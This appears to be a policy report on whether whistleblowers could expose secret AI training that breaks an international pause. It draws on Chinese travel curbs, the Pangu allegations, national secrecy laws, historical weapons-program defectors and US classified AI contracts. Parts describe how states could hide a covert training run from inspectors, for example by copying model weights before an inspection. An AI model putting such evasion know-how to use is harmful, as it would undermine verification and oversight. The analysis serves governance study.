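China has extended travel controls to the staff of private AI companies. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (26 May 2026) reported that top AI professionals at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval for any trip abroad. *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026) said that the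 report's sources were anonymous and that Reuters could not immediately verify it.

Some employers also collect passports. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* traces the controls to DeepSeek in early 2026, but *The Information* reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek staff had handed in their passports.

The State Council, China's cabinet, published new exit rules on 31 July 2026 that took effect on 15 September. The official text, Xinhua's *国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026), lets officials stop a citizen from leaving if that person has broken technology export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. It sets no maximum length for such a ban. Officials must normally give written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, but they need not tell the person about the ban if doing so might affect national security.

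China's immigration authority denies that the rules restrict ordinary travel. A professor at a Chinese police university says in Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026) that officials can impose this kind of ban only on someone who has both broken a rule and potentially endangered security. This limits officials on paper, but Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, warns in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials can define such threats vaguely and easily change the definitions.

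Later in September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) reports that the measures were not a total ban and that it was unclear whether they applied to every restricted employee's family. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) reports that officials had become more worried about losing technology and talent after Meta bought the Chinese AI company Manus for $2 billion, a deal Beijing later made Meta undo.

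The travel controls seem intended to keep technology in China rather than to silence whistleblowers, but they apply to senior researchers and executives, who would be among the most likely to know about covert training. A researcher who cannot take her family abroad has no safe place from which to report a breach, because if she escapes alone, the authorities can still put pressure on her relatives.

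### The Pangu allegations

Travel limits do not stop people from posting online. In mid-2025 Huawei released the weights of its Pangu Pro MoE model. A group calling itself HonestAGI soon published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had adapted the model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B rather than training it from scratch. The group measured how much the attention weights in each layer varied and compared the pattern across layers in the two models. The correlation was 0.927, where 1 is a perfect match, while similar comparisons in the industry usually stay below 0.7, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16*.

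Huawei denied building on another company's model and said it had used some open-source code, as is common in the industry. Then someone claiming to work at Huawei posted anonymously on GitHub, an American site for sharing code. They alleged that a team called the Small Model Lab had repeatedly passed off other companies' models as its own, first Qwen and later DeepSeek-V3. The poster said colleagues had told them that the team deliberately trained on dirty data to remove traces of Qwen. The poster contrasted this with another team that had struggled to train large models from scratch on Huawei's own chips.

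Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed the author's identity or what happened to them. Their silence since then could mean that they stayed anonymous or that someone found them.

If the author really was a Chinese insider, they reached a worldwide audience without leaving the country. But the accusation embarrassed one company and did not obviously involve a state secret. Outsiders could also test part of the accusation, because Huawei had published the weights. A covert project would publish nothing, so an anonymous post about it would need documents to be convincing, and these could help investigators identify the author.

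### Is a Chinese company like a state program?

In some respects, a Chinese AI company resembles a state program more than an American company does. Its senior staff may need the government's permission to travel, as people with access to secrets do. Officials can treat its research as a matter of national security, and an employee who reveals a breach to foreigners could face charges for supplying intelligence. Since 2021, supplying trade secrets to foreign recipients has also been a specific crime, punishable by more than five years in prison in serious cases. An American engineer can also face prison for economic espionage, but she can usually report a breach to her own government, to Congress or to a court without asking whether the government approved the breach.

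However, the 2024 changes mainly affect government agencies and businesses with access to state secrets, according to Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect*. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the rules on work secrets mainly bind government staff. The known travel limits cover selected people, not whole companies. DeepSeek and Alibaba have also published model weights and detailed technical papers, whereas leading American companies keep their best models' weights secret.

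The Chinese government also investigates its own AI companies. InternetUA, citing Gizmodo, reported in September 2026 that China's internet regulator was examining whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had passed users' requests to Claude, an American model. The regulator could also investigate whether companies were complying with a pause in AI development.

Much therefore depends on whether Beijing wants the pause to succeed. If a company were deceiving the government, a Chinese engineer could report the company to officials with the motive and power to stop it. If the government were protecting the company, she would be in much the same position as someone in a state laboratory.

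### Secrecy law in other democracies

British law offers no public-interest defence to someone who exposes a secret government project. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, prosecutors must show that a disclosure by an ordinary official or government contractor was damaging. For members of the intelligence services, any unauthorised disclosure about their work is a crime, whether or not it does harm. In 2002 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that David Shayler, a former MI5 officer, could not argue that he had acted in the public interest. It reasoned that he could have used official channels.

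The Law Commission, which advises the British government on legal reform, recommended a public-interest defence in 2020, but Parliament does not appear to have created one. The Public Interest Disclosure Act might protect a Google DeepMind researcher who reported a broken contract, but it excludes disclosures that are themselves crimes.

Canada allows a limited defence for people whom the law permanently binds to secrecy, such as intelligence officers. The defendant must have acted to reveal a crim​e that someone had committed or was about to commit while working for the government, and the public interest in disclosure must outweigh the interest in secrecy. The defendant must also have first told a senior official and then an independent review body, and received no response within a reasonable time, unless the disclosure was necessary to prevent death or serious injury. Breaking a pause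 would count only if it was a crime under Canadian law. The defence does not cover the separate offences of giving secrets to a foreign government.

Germany comes closest to protecting people who disclose a treaty violation. Under its criminal code, facts are not state secrets if they violate an international arms limit and the government is hiding them from its treaty partners. This exception could cover a secret AI project if courts accepted that the pause was an arms limit. But another section punishes people who give such facts directly to a foreign power, if this seriously endangers Germany's security. The exception therefore mainly helps people who tell the public, and an official who did so might still face a separate charge for breaching official secrecy.

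| Country | Maximum sentence for telling the domestic press | Maximum sentence for telling a foreign government | Public-interest defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 years per count | Life, or death in some cases | None |
| China | 7 years | Life, or death in the gravest cases | None |
| United Kingdom | 2 years | Life, if the purpose harms British interests | None |
| Canada | 14 years | Life | Limited, and not for telling a foreign government |
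| Germany | 5 years, or 10 in especially serious cases | Life | No general defence, but an exception for secret breaches of arms limits |

The Tshwane Principles of 2013, drafted by 22 organisations after consulting more than 500 experts, propose a more generous standard. The principles would protect officials who disclose wrongdoing, including dangers to public health and safety, whatever their motives. An official could go to the public if internal channels had failed or were likely to lead to a cover-up, provided that she revealed no more than necessary. An official whose disclosure did not meet these conditions could still defend herself in court by showing that its public benefit outweighed the harm.

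The principles also state that governments should not hide that they have or are acquiring weapons of mass destruction, though they may keep the technical details secret. A similar rule for AI would let an insider reveal that a forbidden project existed while keeping its methods confidential. But the principles do not bind any government, and China is unlikely to adopt them.

### An agreement that is easier to check on one side

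These differences could make a pause easier to check in America than in China. Nobody has measured how likely a Chinese insider is to speak, but suppose the chance were 1 in 10,000 per year, compared with 1 in 100 for an American insider. A secret one-year project with 287 people would then have a 94% chance of at least one disclosure in America and a 3% chance in China.

If every disclosure led to discovery, Parshall's inspection rule would deter the American government unless it valued the secret model at about 17 times the penalty or more, but would deter the Chinese government only if it valued the model at less than about 3% of the penalty. The United States would then have good reason to demand more inspections or sensors in China to make up for the lower chance of insider disclosure there. China might reject unequal inspections, but with equal ones a secret Chinese project would still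 be less likely to be discovered than an American one.

Openness could also make the United States' own promise more believable. But Chinese officials might not trust a report in an American newspaper, or take the absence of one as proof of compliance, especially while the US government is prosecuting people who talk to reporters.

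## How often have insiders exposed secret state programs?

Several states have secretly built weapons that they had promised not to build, and insiders eventually exposed some of these programs. This usually took years, and most of the insiders spoke from abroad. These programs are the closest available evidence of how long a state could hide AI development from the other parties to a pause.

### Germany's forbidden air force

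The Treaty of Versailles, which took effect in 1920, limited the German army to 100,000 soldiers and banned a German air force. The army soon began evading both restrictions. In 1922–23 it helped the aircraft maker Junkers set up production in Soviet Russia, and outsiders noticed quickly. A cable of the time, *German Aircraft*, reported that by March 1923 French newspapers were describing German aircraft factories there, including one with 1,000 workers.

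Insiders added details over the next few years. Dockworkers in the port of Stettin saw freighters bringing Soviet artillery shells for the army, and admitted taking extra pay to keep quiet. On 16 December 1926 Philipp Scheidemann, a Social Democrat, described the secret rearmament in parliament, where the law protected him from prosecution for his speech. Parliament voted the government out the next day by 249 to 171, according to an extract from Frank McDonough's history *The Weimar Years* in Far Outliers' *Russo-German Rearmament, 1926* (2024).

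The rearmament continued under later governments. Tscheu (2026) finds in *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism* that official support for it grew in the late 1920s. The Allied governments already knew about most of the violations and tolerated some. German diplomats worried more that foreign voters would read about the violations and press their own governments to act.

In March 1929 *Die Weltbühne*, a magazine edited by Carl von Ossietzky, published an article by the aircraft designer Walter Kreiser on Germany's secret air force. In November 1931 the German supreme court sentenced both men to 18 months in prison. In a similar case in 1923, the court had reasoned that the Treaty of Versailles bound states, not their citizens, who had to put their own country first even when it was breaking the law.

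The German Foreign Office had tried to stall the case because a conviction would suggest that the article was true. After the conviction, the *New York Evening Post* argued that the court had confirmed the accusation. A government that prosecuted someone for revealing a secret AI project would also risk appearing to confirm the disclosure.

Kreiser fled to France and published reports on the secret trial. Ossietzky served about seven months before an amnesty freed him. In February 1933 the Nazis arrested him again, and guards severely mistreated him in a concentration camp, according to the German Resistance Memorial Center's *Carl von Ossietzky*. He won the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935 and died in 1938, still under guard. West Germany created its legal exception for secret breaches of arms limits 30 years later.

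### Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet Union hid a much larger program for longer. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing such weapons, when the treaty took effect in March 1975. Its leaders had already decided to expand their program, and they hid much of it inside a civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's first deputy director, told the US Congress in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations* (1998) that over 60,000 people worked on the weapons by the late 1980s. He had been responsible for about 32,000 of them.

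Most of the scientists, engineers and technicians in the Soviet biological warfare program did not know the purpose of their work. *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) describes the cover stories, known as "legends", that hid it. For example, scientists working on a dangerous virus might officially be developing a vaccine. A local official who asked about an institute would hear that its research was defensive and therefore secret. The Soviet Union also had a real defensive program, which made these stories plausible.

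Western governments became suspicious after anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The first senior insider to speak was Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. He asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris in October 1989, more than 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. The Federation of American Scientists reports that he revealed a biological weapons program ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated.

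British intelligence questioned Pasechnik for several years, and no newspaper identified him until 1994. Britain and the United States pressed Moscow in private, which led to inspections of Biopreparat sites in 1991. Alibek, who left for the United States in 1992 and supplied many more details, later told Congress that the Soviets had covered up the evidence as best they could. Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, banned the work in April 1992.

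The two men deserve only part of the credit. Mikhail Gorbachev had already ordered a gradual reduction in 1987, and the Soviet Union had collapsed by the time of Yeltsin's ban. The men mainly exposed the civilian half of the program. Alibek said in 1998 that foreign inspectors had never visited the main military sites, and Zilinskas wrote in 2006 that nobody from the defence ministry had yet told the truth about its role.

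### Taiwan's nuclear program

Taiwan's program ended more decisively, because the insider reported to a government that could shut it down. Taiwan began the program in 1966, two years after China's first nuclear test. In 1970 it ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and it later made further promises to the United States. Its nuclear research institute had more than 1,100 staff by 1985, according to FAS.

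The CIA had concluded by 1974 that Taiwan wanted the option of building a nuclear weapon, but American officials could not disprove its claim that the research was civilian. Chang Hsien-yi, an army colonel who became the institute's deputy director, helped them disprove it. Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* reports that Chang agreed to talk to the CIA on a 1980 trip to the United States and became a regular informant in 1984. He met a case officer every few months in safehouses around Taipei and photographed sensitive documents. Chang says he acted because he feared the program would provoke a war with China.

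Chang was recruited as a regular informant eighteen years after the program began. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program* concludes that he was not spying in the 1970s, so somebody else was probably informing the United States then.

Once Chang was in place, a new violation did not last long. In 1987, the institute began building a facility that could separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, in violation of Taiwan's commitments, according to NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit. The CIA took Chang and his family to the United States in January 1988. By late March, Taiwan had stopped building a secret plutonium plant and shut down its largest civilian reactor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988).

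Taiwan gave in because it depended on the United States for security and reactor fuel. The Reagan administration also had reason to hurry because it feared a general might seize power and order the production of bombs. No outside government has the kind of power over the United States or China that Washington had over Taiwan. Chang has never returned to Taiwan, where some people still call him a traitor.

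### Iraq's two disclosures

Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons program for about ten years while it belonged to the NPT. Davis and Kay estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the program employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers between 1981 and 1991. International inspectors regularly visited two declared reactors at Tuwaitha while Iraqi scientists at the same site developed machines to enrich uranium. The inspectors were there to account for declared nuclear material, not to search the site. Similarly, inspectors who checked only the declared jobs in a data centre could miss a secret training run in the next room.

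Iraq's program became known only after the country had lost the Gulf War and accepted much stricter inspections. In May 1991, during the first inspection, an Iraqi electrical engineer fled and revealed a huge project based on calutrons, machines that use magnets to separate uranium isotopes. American analysts had discounted the possibility of such a project because they considered calutrons slow and inefficient, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. Davis and Kay, who took part in the inspections, judge that Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from enough material for a bomb.

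Gsponer (2001), an outsider, says in *Iraq's calutrons* that he concluded in 1979 that Iraq had chosen this method, but he did not write a report about it until 1995.

The second disclosure came from Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons industry and fled to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq then led inspectors to a huge collection of documents at a chicken farm and blamed Kamel for hiding them. According to PBS, inspectors learned they had missed far more than they had suspected, even after four years of unusually intrusive searches.

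Kamel's own testimony was more reassuring than the documents. According to UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), the UN commission's record of his interview, he said that "nothing remained" of Iraq's biological weapons and that Iraq had destroyed its missiles but kept the blueprints. Investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion broadly confirmed this. But even a very senior insider can be wrong or lie about part of what he knows. Kamel denied that Iraq had ordered a rushed attempt to build a bomb in 1990, although the Iraqi government had just admitted it.

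Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 after Saddam promised to pardon him, and gunmen killed him within days. Before the 2003 war, American leaders cited his defection as evidence of Iraqi weapons. Democracy Now! contrasts their speeches with the interview record, in which Kamel said the weapons no longer existed.

### Programs outside the treaty

Israel never joined the NPT, so its nuclear weapons did not violate the treaty. It began building its reactor at Dimona in about 1958 and told the United States that the site was for peaceful research. About 2,700 people worked there by the 1980s. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who had lost his job there, gave *The Sunday Times* his account and dozens of photographs in London in 1986. Israeli agents lured him to Rome, abducted him and took him to Israel, where a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He spent more than 11 of them in solitary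 confinement.

Vanunu's disclosure did not change Israel's policy of neither confirming nor denying that it has nuclear weapons. US intelligence agencies had already concluded by 1974 that Israel had produced nuclear weapons, and American governments had chosen not to press Israel about them. His case resembles Ossietzky's, since each man exposed to the public a program that foreign governments already knew about and largely accepted.

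No employee of South Africa's nuclear weapons program is known to have told the public about it, although roughly 1,000 people took part over its life. The government approved work on nuclear explosives in 1974 and built six bombs. Other governments strongly suspected what it was doing because a Soviet satellite had photographed its test site in the Kalahari Desert in 1977. South Africa dismantled the bombs before it joined the NPT in 1991, and President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about them in March 1993.

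### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bombs, broke no agreement either. It shows that a state can hide a huge project from the public even when a rival knows about it. The US Army took charge in 1942, and about 130,000 people worked on the project at its peak in 1944. The public learned about it only when the government announced the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945.

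Most Manhattan Project workers did not know what they were making. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, young women adjusted dials on calutrons without knowing that the machines enriched uranium. Army investigators still found more than 1,500 cases of secret information reaching people who were not entitled to it, but none exposed the project to the public. Wartime patriotism helped keep the secret, as did censors who asked newspapers not to mention atomic research.

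Moral objections did not lead to public disclosure. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory in late 1944 after he learned that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why.

The Soviet Union had sources inside Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had begun spying in Britain in 1941, passed on detailed designs. So did Theodore Hall, who started spying as a teenager. Stalin already knew about the atomic bomb when President Truman told him in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon.

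If the United States had been breaking an agreement with the Soviet Union, these spies would have exposed the breach to the Soviets. But they also gave the Soviets the means to catch up. A government that learned about a rival's secret AI model through spies might steal the model and keep quiet, and both sides would then be breaking the pause.

### Curveball and the problem of false informants

Some informants invent the programs they claim to expose. In 1999 an Iraqi chemical engineer, Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, asked for asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories, which he said he had helped build. The Germans shared his reports with the United States, where he was code-named Curveball. US Secretary of State Colin Powell used his story in February 2003 to argue for war. Investigators found no such laboratories after the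 invasion, and in 2011 al-Janabi admitted that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

American intelligence officers did not interview Curveball before the war, and some German and American officials had warned that he was unreliable. He sounded convincing because he had worked at the site he described. Satellite photographs showed a wall where he said trucks drove in and out, but analysts explained this away. UN inspectors had seen similar fabrications before. In his 1995 interview, Kamel dismissed a supposed Iraqi nuclear document as a forgery, and the inspectors agreed.

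The rarer genuine disclosures are, the less a single report proves. Suppose a state has a 5% chance of secretly breaking a pause in a given year. If it does, there is a 3% chance that an insider reports it, the figure used earlier for a hypothetical Chinese project. There is also a 1% chance that somebody makes up a report, whether or not the state is breaking the pause. If a report then arrives, the chance that the state is breaking the pause is only about 17%, which would justify an inspection but not a war.

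If the chance of a genuine report were instead 94%, the figure used for the American project, the same kind of report would mean about an 83% chance of a breach. Listeners should therefore be more cautious about a lone informant from a secretive state, although his claims are also harder to check.

### What the cases have in common

| Program | People involved | Who spoke, and to whom | Years before an insider spoke | What followed |
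|---|---|---|---|---|
| German rearmament with Soviet help, from 1922 | Unknown | Dockworkers, whose account reached politicians by 1926 | About 4 | The government fell, but rearmament continued |
| Soviet biological weapons, in breach from 1975 | Over 60,000 | Pasechnik (1989) to British intelligence; Alibek (1992) to the US | 14 | Inspections, then an official ban in 1992; the main military sites stayed closed |
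| Taiwanese nuclear program, from 1966 | Over 1,100 at the main institute | Chang (from 1984) to the CIA | 18, though the US probably had earlier sources | The US made Taiwan close the program in 1988 |
| Iraqi nuclear program, from 1981 | About 27,000 | An engineer (1991) to American officials | 10 | Inspectors uncovered the enrichment project |
| Iraq's concealment from UN inspectors, from 1991 | Unknown | Kamel (1995) to UN inspectors and others | 4 | Iraq handed over documents |
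| Israeli nuclear program, from about 1958 (no treaty breach) | About 2,700 | Vanunu (1986) to a British newspaper | 28 | Israel imprisoned Vanunu and kept its weapons |
| South African bombs, from 1974 (no treaty breach) | About 1,000 | No insider is known to have told the public | None in 19 years | The president disclosed the program |
| Manhattan Project, from 1942 (no treaty breach) | About 130,000 at its peak | Fuchs, Hall and others to Soviet intelligence | Under 2 | The Soviet Union built its own bomb sooner |

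Insiders usually left their country before speaking out. Pasechnik, Alibek, Kamel, Vanunu and the Iraqi engineer all told their stories after leaving, as Edward Snowden did later. Chang first talked to the CIA abroad, although he then spied from inside Taiwan for four years. Germany, which had opposition parties and a fairly free press, was the only country where people exposed a treaty violation from home. China's limits on travel by AI staff would therefore obstruct the most common route to disclosure.

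Most of these insiders went to a foreign government or to UN inspectors rather than to the public, and their disclosures achieved more than public ones did. Foreign pressure closed or exposed the programs in Taiwan and Iraq and helped to curb the Soviet one, while publicity did not stop German rearmament or the Israeli program. This is probably more because the recipients were able and willing to act than because the reports were secret. Insiders who go to a foreign government risk the harshest charges, and the public may hear nothing for years, as happened with Pasechnik.

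Several of the most useful sources were senior. Pasechnik ran an institute, Alibek and Chang were deputy directors, and Kamel had been a minister. Leaders may be the only people in a compartmentalised program who know enough to expose it, although their responsibility for the breach might seem to make them poor sources. An AI project that automated most of its research would still have leaders, and one of them might change sides.

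### How reliable is the record?

The table omits programs that nobody exposed. If a state secretly broke a treaty and later destroyed the evidence, historians may never learn of it. South Africa's program might have remained a strong suspicion if its president had stayed silent. Intelligence agencies may also know about programs they have never revealed. The true intervals are therefore probably longer than these cases suggest, and the share of programs that insiders expose is unknown.

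Other errors have the opposite effect, making the time before an insider's disclosure look too long. The table dates each program from its beginning, when it may have had few staff and little to hide. Informants who are not publicly known may also have spoken earlier, as somebody probably did in Taiwan.

The same cases give very rough leak rates. If 60,000 people had worked on Soviet biological weapons throughout the 14 years before Pasechnik spoke, that would be one major disclosure in 840,000 person-years, or about 1.2 per million person-years. For the Iraqi nuclear program, one disclosure among 27,000 people over ten years gives a rate of about 3.7 per million. Both rates are below the lowest that Grimes calculated from American secrets.

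These rates are low mainly because most staff did not know enough to expose anything. If only 600 people understood the Soviet program, which is a guess, the rate would be about 1 in 8,400 per informed person per year. At that rate, a secret AI project with 287 informed staff would have about a 3% chance of being exposed by an insider in a year.

### Would an AI program finish first?

A nuclear or biological weapons program takes many years, but a developer can complete a large training run in months. Insiders exposed five of the programs in the table to foreign governments or the public, excluding the wartime Manhattan Project and counting Iraq once, from 1981. The median time before an insider spoke was 14 years. If half of all secret programs went that long without insider disclosure, and the risk were the same every year, the chance of an insider exposing a program within six months would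 be about 2.4%.

That may be too pessimistic for AI. A state that needed a new data centre would have to start building it well before training began, which would give builders and suppliers more time to talk. Many AI researchers already fear the technology they are developing, whereas the Soviet Union could tell its biologists that they were making vaccines. Taiwan's plutonium plant also shows that an insider already in contact with an outside government can help stop a new violation within about a year.

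However, a disclosure takes time to have an effect. More than two years passed between Pasechnik's escape and Yeltsin's ban, and nearly four between Chang's recruitment as a regular informant and the closure of Taiwan's program. Closing a weapons plant late is still worthwhile, because its owner has to rebuild it. Taiwan needed 50 concrete trucks to make its plutonium plant unusable, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. But a state that had finished training a forbidden AI model could copy it onto a few drives before inspectors arrived.

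## What protection remains when an AI company works for the state?

A company's AI project can gradually become a state program. The company may start by selling a chatbot to civil servants and later train a secret model for the military. As this happens, the law that applies to an employee who speaks out changes.

| Stage | Example | What governs an employee who speaks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary government sales | Officials use a commercial model for unclassified office work | Company contracts and whistleblower laws such as SB 53, often with extra protection for contractors' staff |
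| Classified contracts | Company staff with security clearances run a model on secret networks | Secrecy law for classified facts; the same laws as above for everything else |
| Government-directed security | The company owns the research, but officials restrict who may see or share it | Whistleblower laws still apply, but some disclosures become crimes |
| A nationalised or centralised project | Researchers from several companies work together behind government security | Mainly secrecy law; job protection depends on who employs them |

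One company can be at several of these stages at once. An engineer with a clearance may share an office with one who has none, and only the cleared engineer may know what a computing cluster is being used for.

### Classified work in 2026

Most leading American AI companies now do some classified work. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a Pentagon deal worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for military use. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the prototypes became the basis of tools on the military's classified networks. He draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit.

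In May 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on those networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It also offers commercial models for unclassified work through a portal called GenAI.mil. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported the arrival of two more in August.

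OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes how one classified deal works. The model stays in the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safety software. Company engineers with security clearances help the government use it, and safety researchers with clearances also take part. The NSA and other military intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement. OpenAI could end the contract if the government broke its terms, but an engineer who saw a violation might be unable to tell the public without revealing classified information.

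The Pentagon had also asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Such a tool would be poorly suited to Baker and colleagues' proposal that AI systems should refuse to help breach a pause.

Anthropic lost its place on the classified networks after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and by September had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a court in Washington upheld the label by two votes to one, a month after a judge in San Francisco struck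 down a parallel label as unlawful retaliation. Anthropic has asked the full Washington court to reconsider, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes companies to punishment whenever they refuse a Pentagon demand, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A company could face the same pressure if it wanted to keep a pause that its government wanted to break.

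None of these agreements is known to involve secretly training a more powerful model, but they give companies the cleared staff and secure networks that such a project would need. Outsiders can see little of the work. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, criticizes the Pentagon for releasing "no meaningful information" about the contracts' safeguards against misuse.

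### Protection for contractors' staff

Military work can strengthen an employee's rights. Section 4701 of Title 10 of the US Code bars defence contractors and subcontractors from punishing staff who report gross waste, a violation of law related to a defence contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A similar statute covers contractors of civilian agencies. Outside these two statutes, federal law generally protects only government employees when they warn of dangers that break no law.

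An employee can take her report to a member of Congress, an inspector general, the officials who oversee the contract, law enforcement or a manager with authority to investigate. If the company retaliates, she can complain to the department's inspector general. She can sue if the department denies her a remedy or fails to act within 210 days.

Section 4701's wording on public dangers does not require a connection to the contract. An engineer at a company with a Pentagon contract might therefore be able to report a dangerous commercial training run under the section, even if the military had nothing to do with the run. But a court could decide that Congress meant to require a connection.

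The statute gives nobody a new right to disclose classified information. It also does not cover employees of intelligence agencies' contractors when they report on intelligence activities. Those workers have separate protection, but they must rely on the executive branch to enforce it. Staff at some AI companies may also fall outside section 4701 because it refers to contracts and grants, while the Pentagon's 2025 award to OpenAI was an "other transaction agreement", a flexible arrangement that avoids most procurement rules.

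### Exemptions in AI law

SB 53 gives whistleblowers less protection when the danger comes from government work. LawAI notes that the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Suppose a safety researcher learns that her company is training a model for the Pentagon that could help design biological weapons. She might have no right under SB 53 to report the danger unless the project broke a law.

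The legal form of a pause matters here too, because the exclusion applies only to "lawful" activity. It would not cover a secret run that violated a statute, but it probably would cover one that broke only a president's promise. It is also unclear whether a company's training run under a federal contract counts as the government's activity or the company's own.

The exclusion affects only reports about dangers, so employees could still report that the company had violated its published framework. But SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a contract required work that the framework prohibited, the company could argue that it had not violated SB 53. No California law can authorise someone to give classified documents to the state's Attorney General.

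The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company does the work. If a company also sells the system to civilians, the Act still governs the civilian use. An insider at a purely military project would normally have no breach of the AI Act to report, and so could not use the Whistleblower Directive's protection for reporting one.

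### When the evidence is secret

An employee who reports through the right channel can still lose her retaliation case because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of court. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the accident report. Under that rule, the head of a department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. The judge then decides, sometimes without reading the evidence, whether there is a reasonable danger that it would expose military secrets.

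If the judge accepts the claim, the evidence is excluded, however badly the employee needs it. The judge may dismiss the lawsuit if the employee cannot prove her case without the evidence, if the employer cannot fairly defend itself, or if a trial would risk exposing the secret. The second ground could undermine SB 53's most useful rule, which makes the company prove it would have fired her anyway. A company could say its true reason was classified, and the court might then dismiss the case.

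This happened to Sibel Edmonds, a contract translator whom the FBI fired in 2002 after she reported security problems and misconduct in her unit. A judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2004 because of the state secrets privilege. In January 2005 the Justice Department's inspector general found that her complaints were at least a contributing factor in the FBI's decision to fire her. An appeals court still upheld the dismissal of her lawsuit that year.

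The government can also invoke the privilege when someone sues a private company. In 2010 the federal appeals court that covers California voted 6–5 to dismiss a case against Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary accused of helping the CIA fly prisoners to countries where they faced torture. The government had intervened in the case, although it was not a defendant. It could do the same if an engineer sued an AI company over a classified project. Judges can reject such a claim, and a case that depended on unclassified emails might survive.

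### How a government could make private research secret

The simplest way for a government to make a company's AI research secret is to pay for it. If the company accepts a contract for secret research, the government gains control over the results and can therefore classify them. A defence contract can also stop the company from releasing unclassified information about the work without approval. A company may accept such terms willingly because they also protect its methods from competitors.

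Export controls can apply even to research that the government did not fund. If officials put a technology on the control list, a company may need a licence to share it abroad, or even with a foreign citizen in its own office. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule controlling the weights of the most powerful closed models, but in May it announced that it would not enforce it. A similar control on training methods could make it a crime for an engineer to send detailed logs to foreign inspectors. Telling them only that a training run existed would be much less likely to violate such a control.

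Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency concludes that publication would harm national security, even if the inventor used no government money. The orders last a year, but officials can renew them indefinitely, and violating one can bring two years in prison. About 6,000 have been in force in recent years. In 1978 the computer scientist George Davida received one for an encryption device he had developed at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and the government withdrew it after a public outcry.

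Secrecy orders would do little to hide a covert training run, because they cover only inventions for which someone has sought a patent. AI companies can keep their best training methods as trade secrets instead of applying for patents.

### The argument over a central project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024 over an alleged leak, wants the government to go much further. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the United States will have some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge their efforts, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The researchers might formally remain private employees, as at Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

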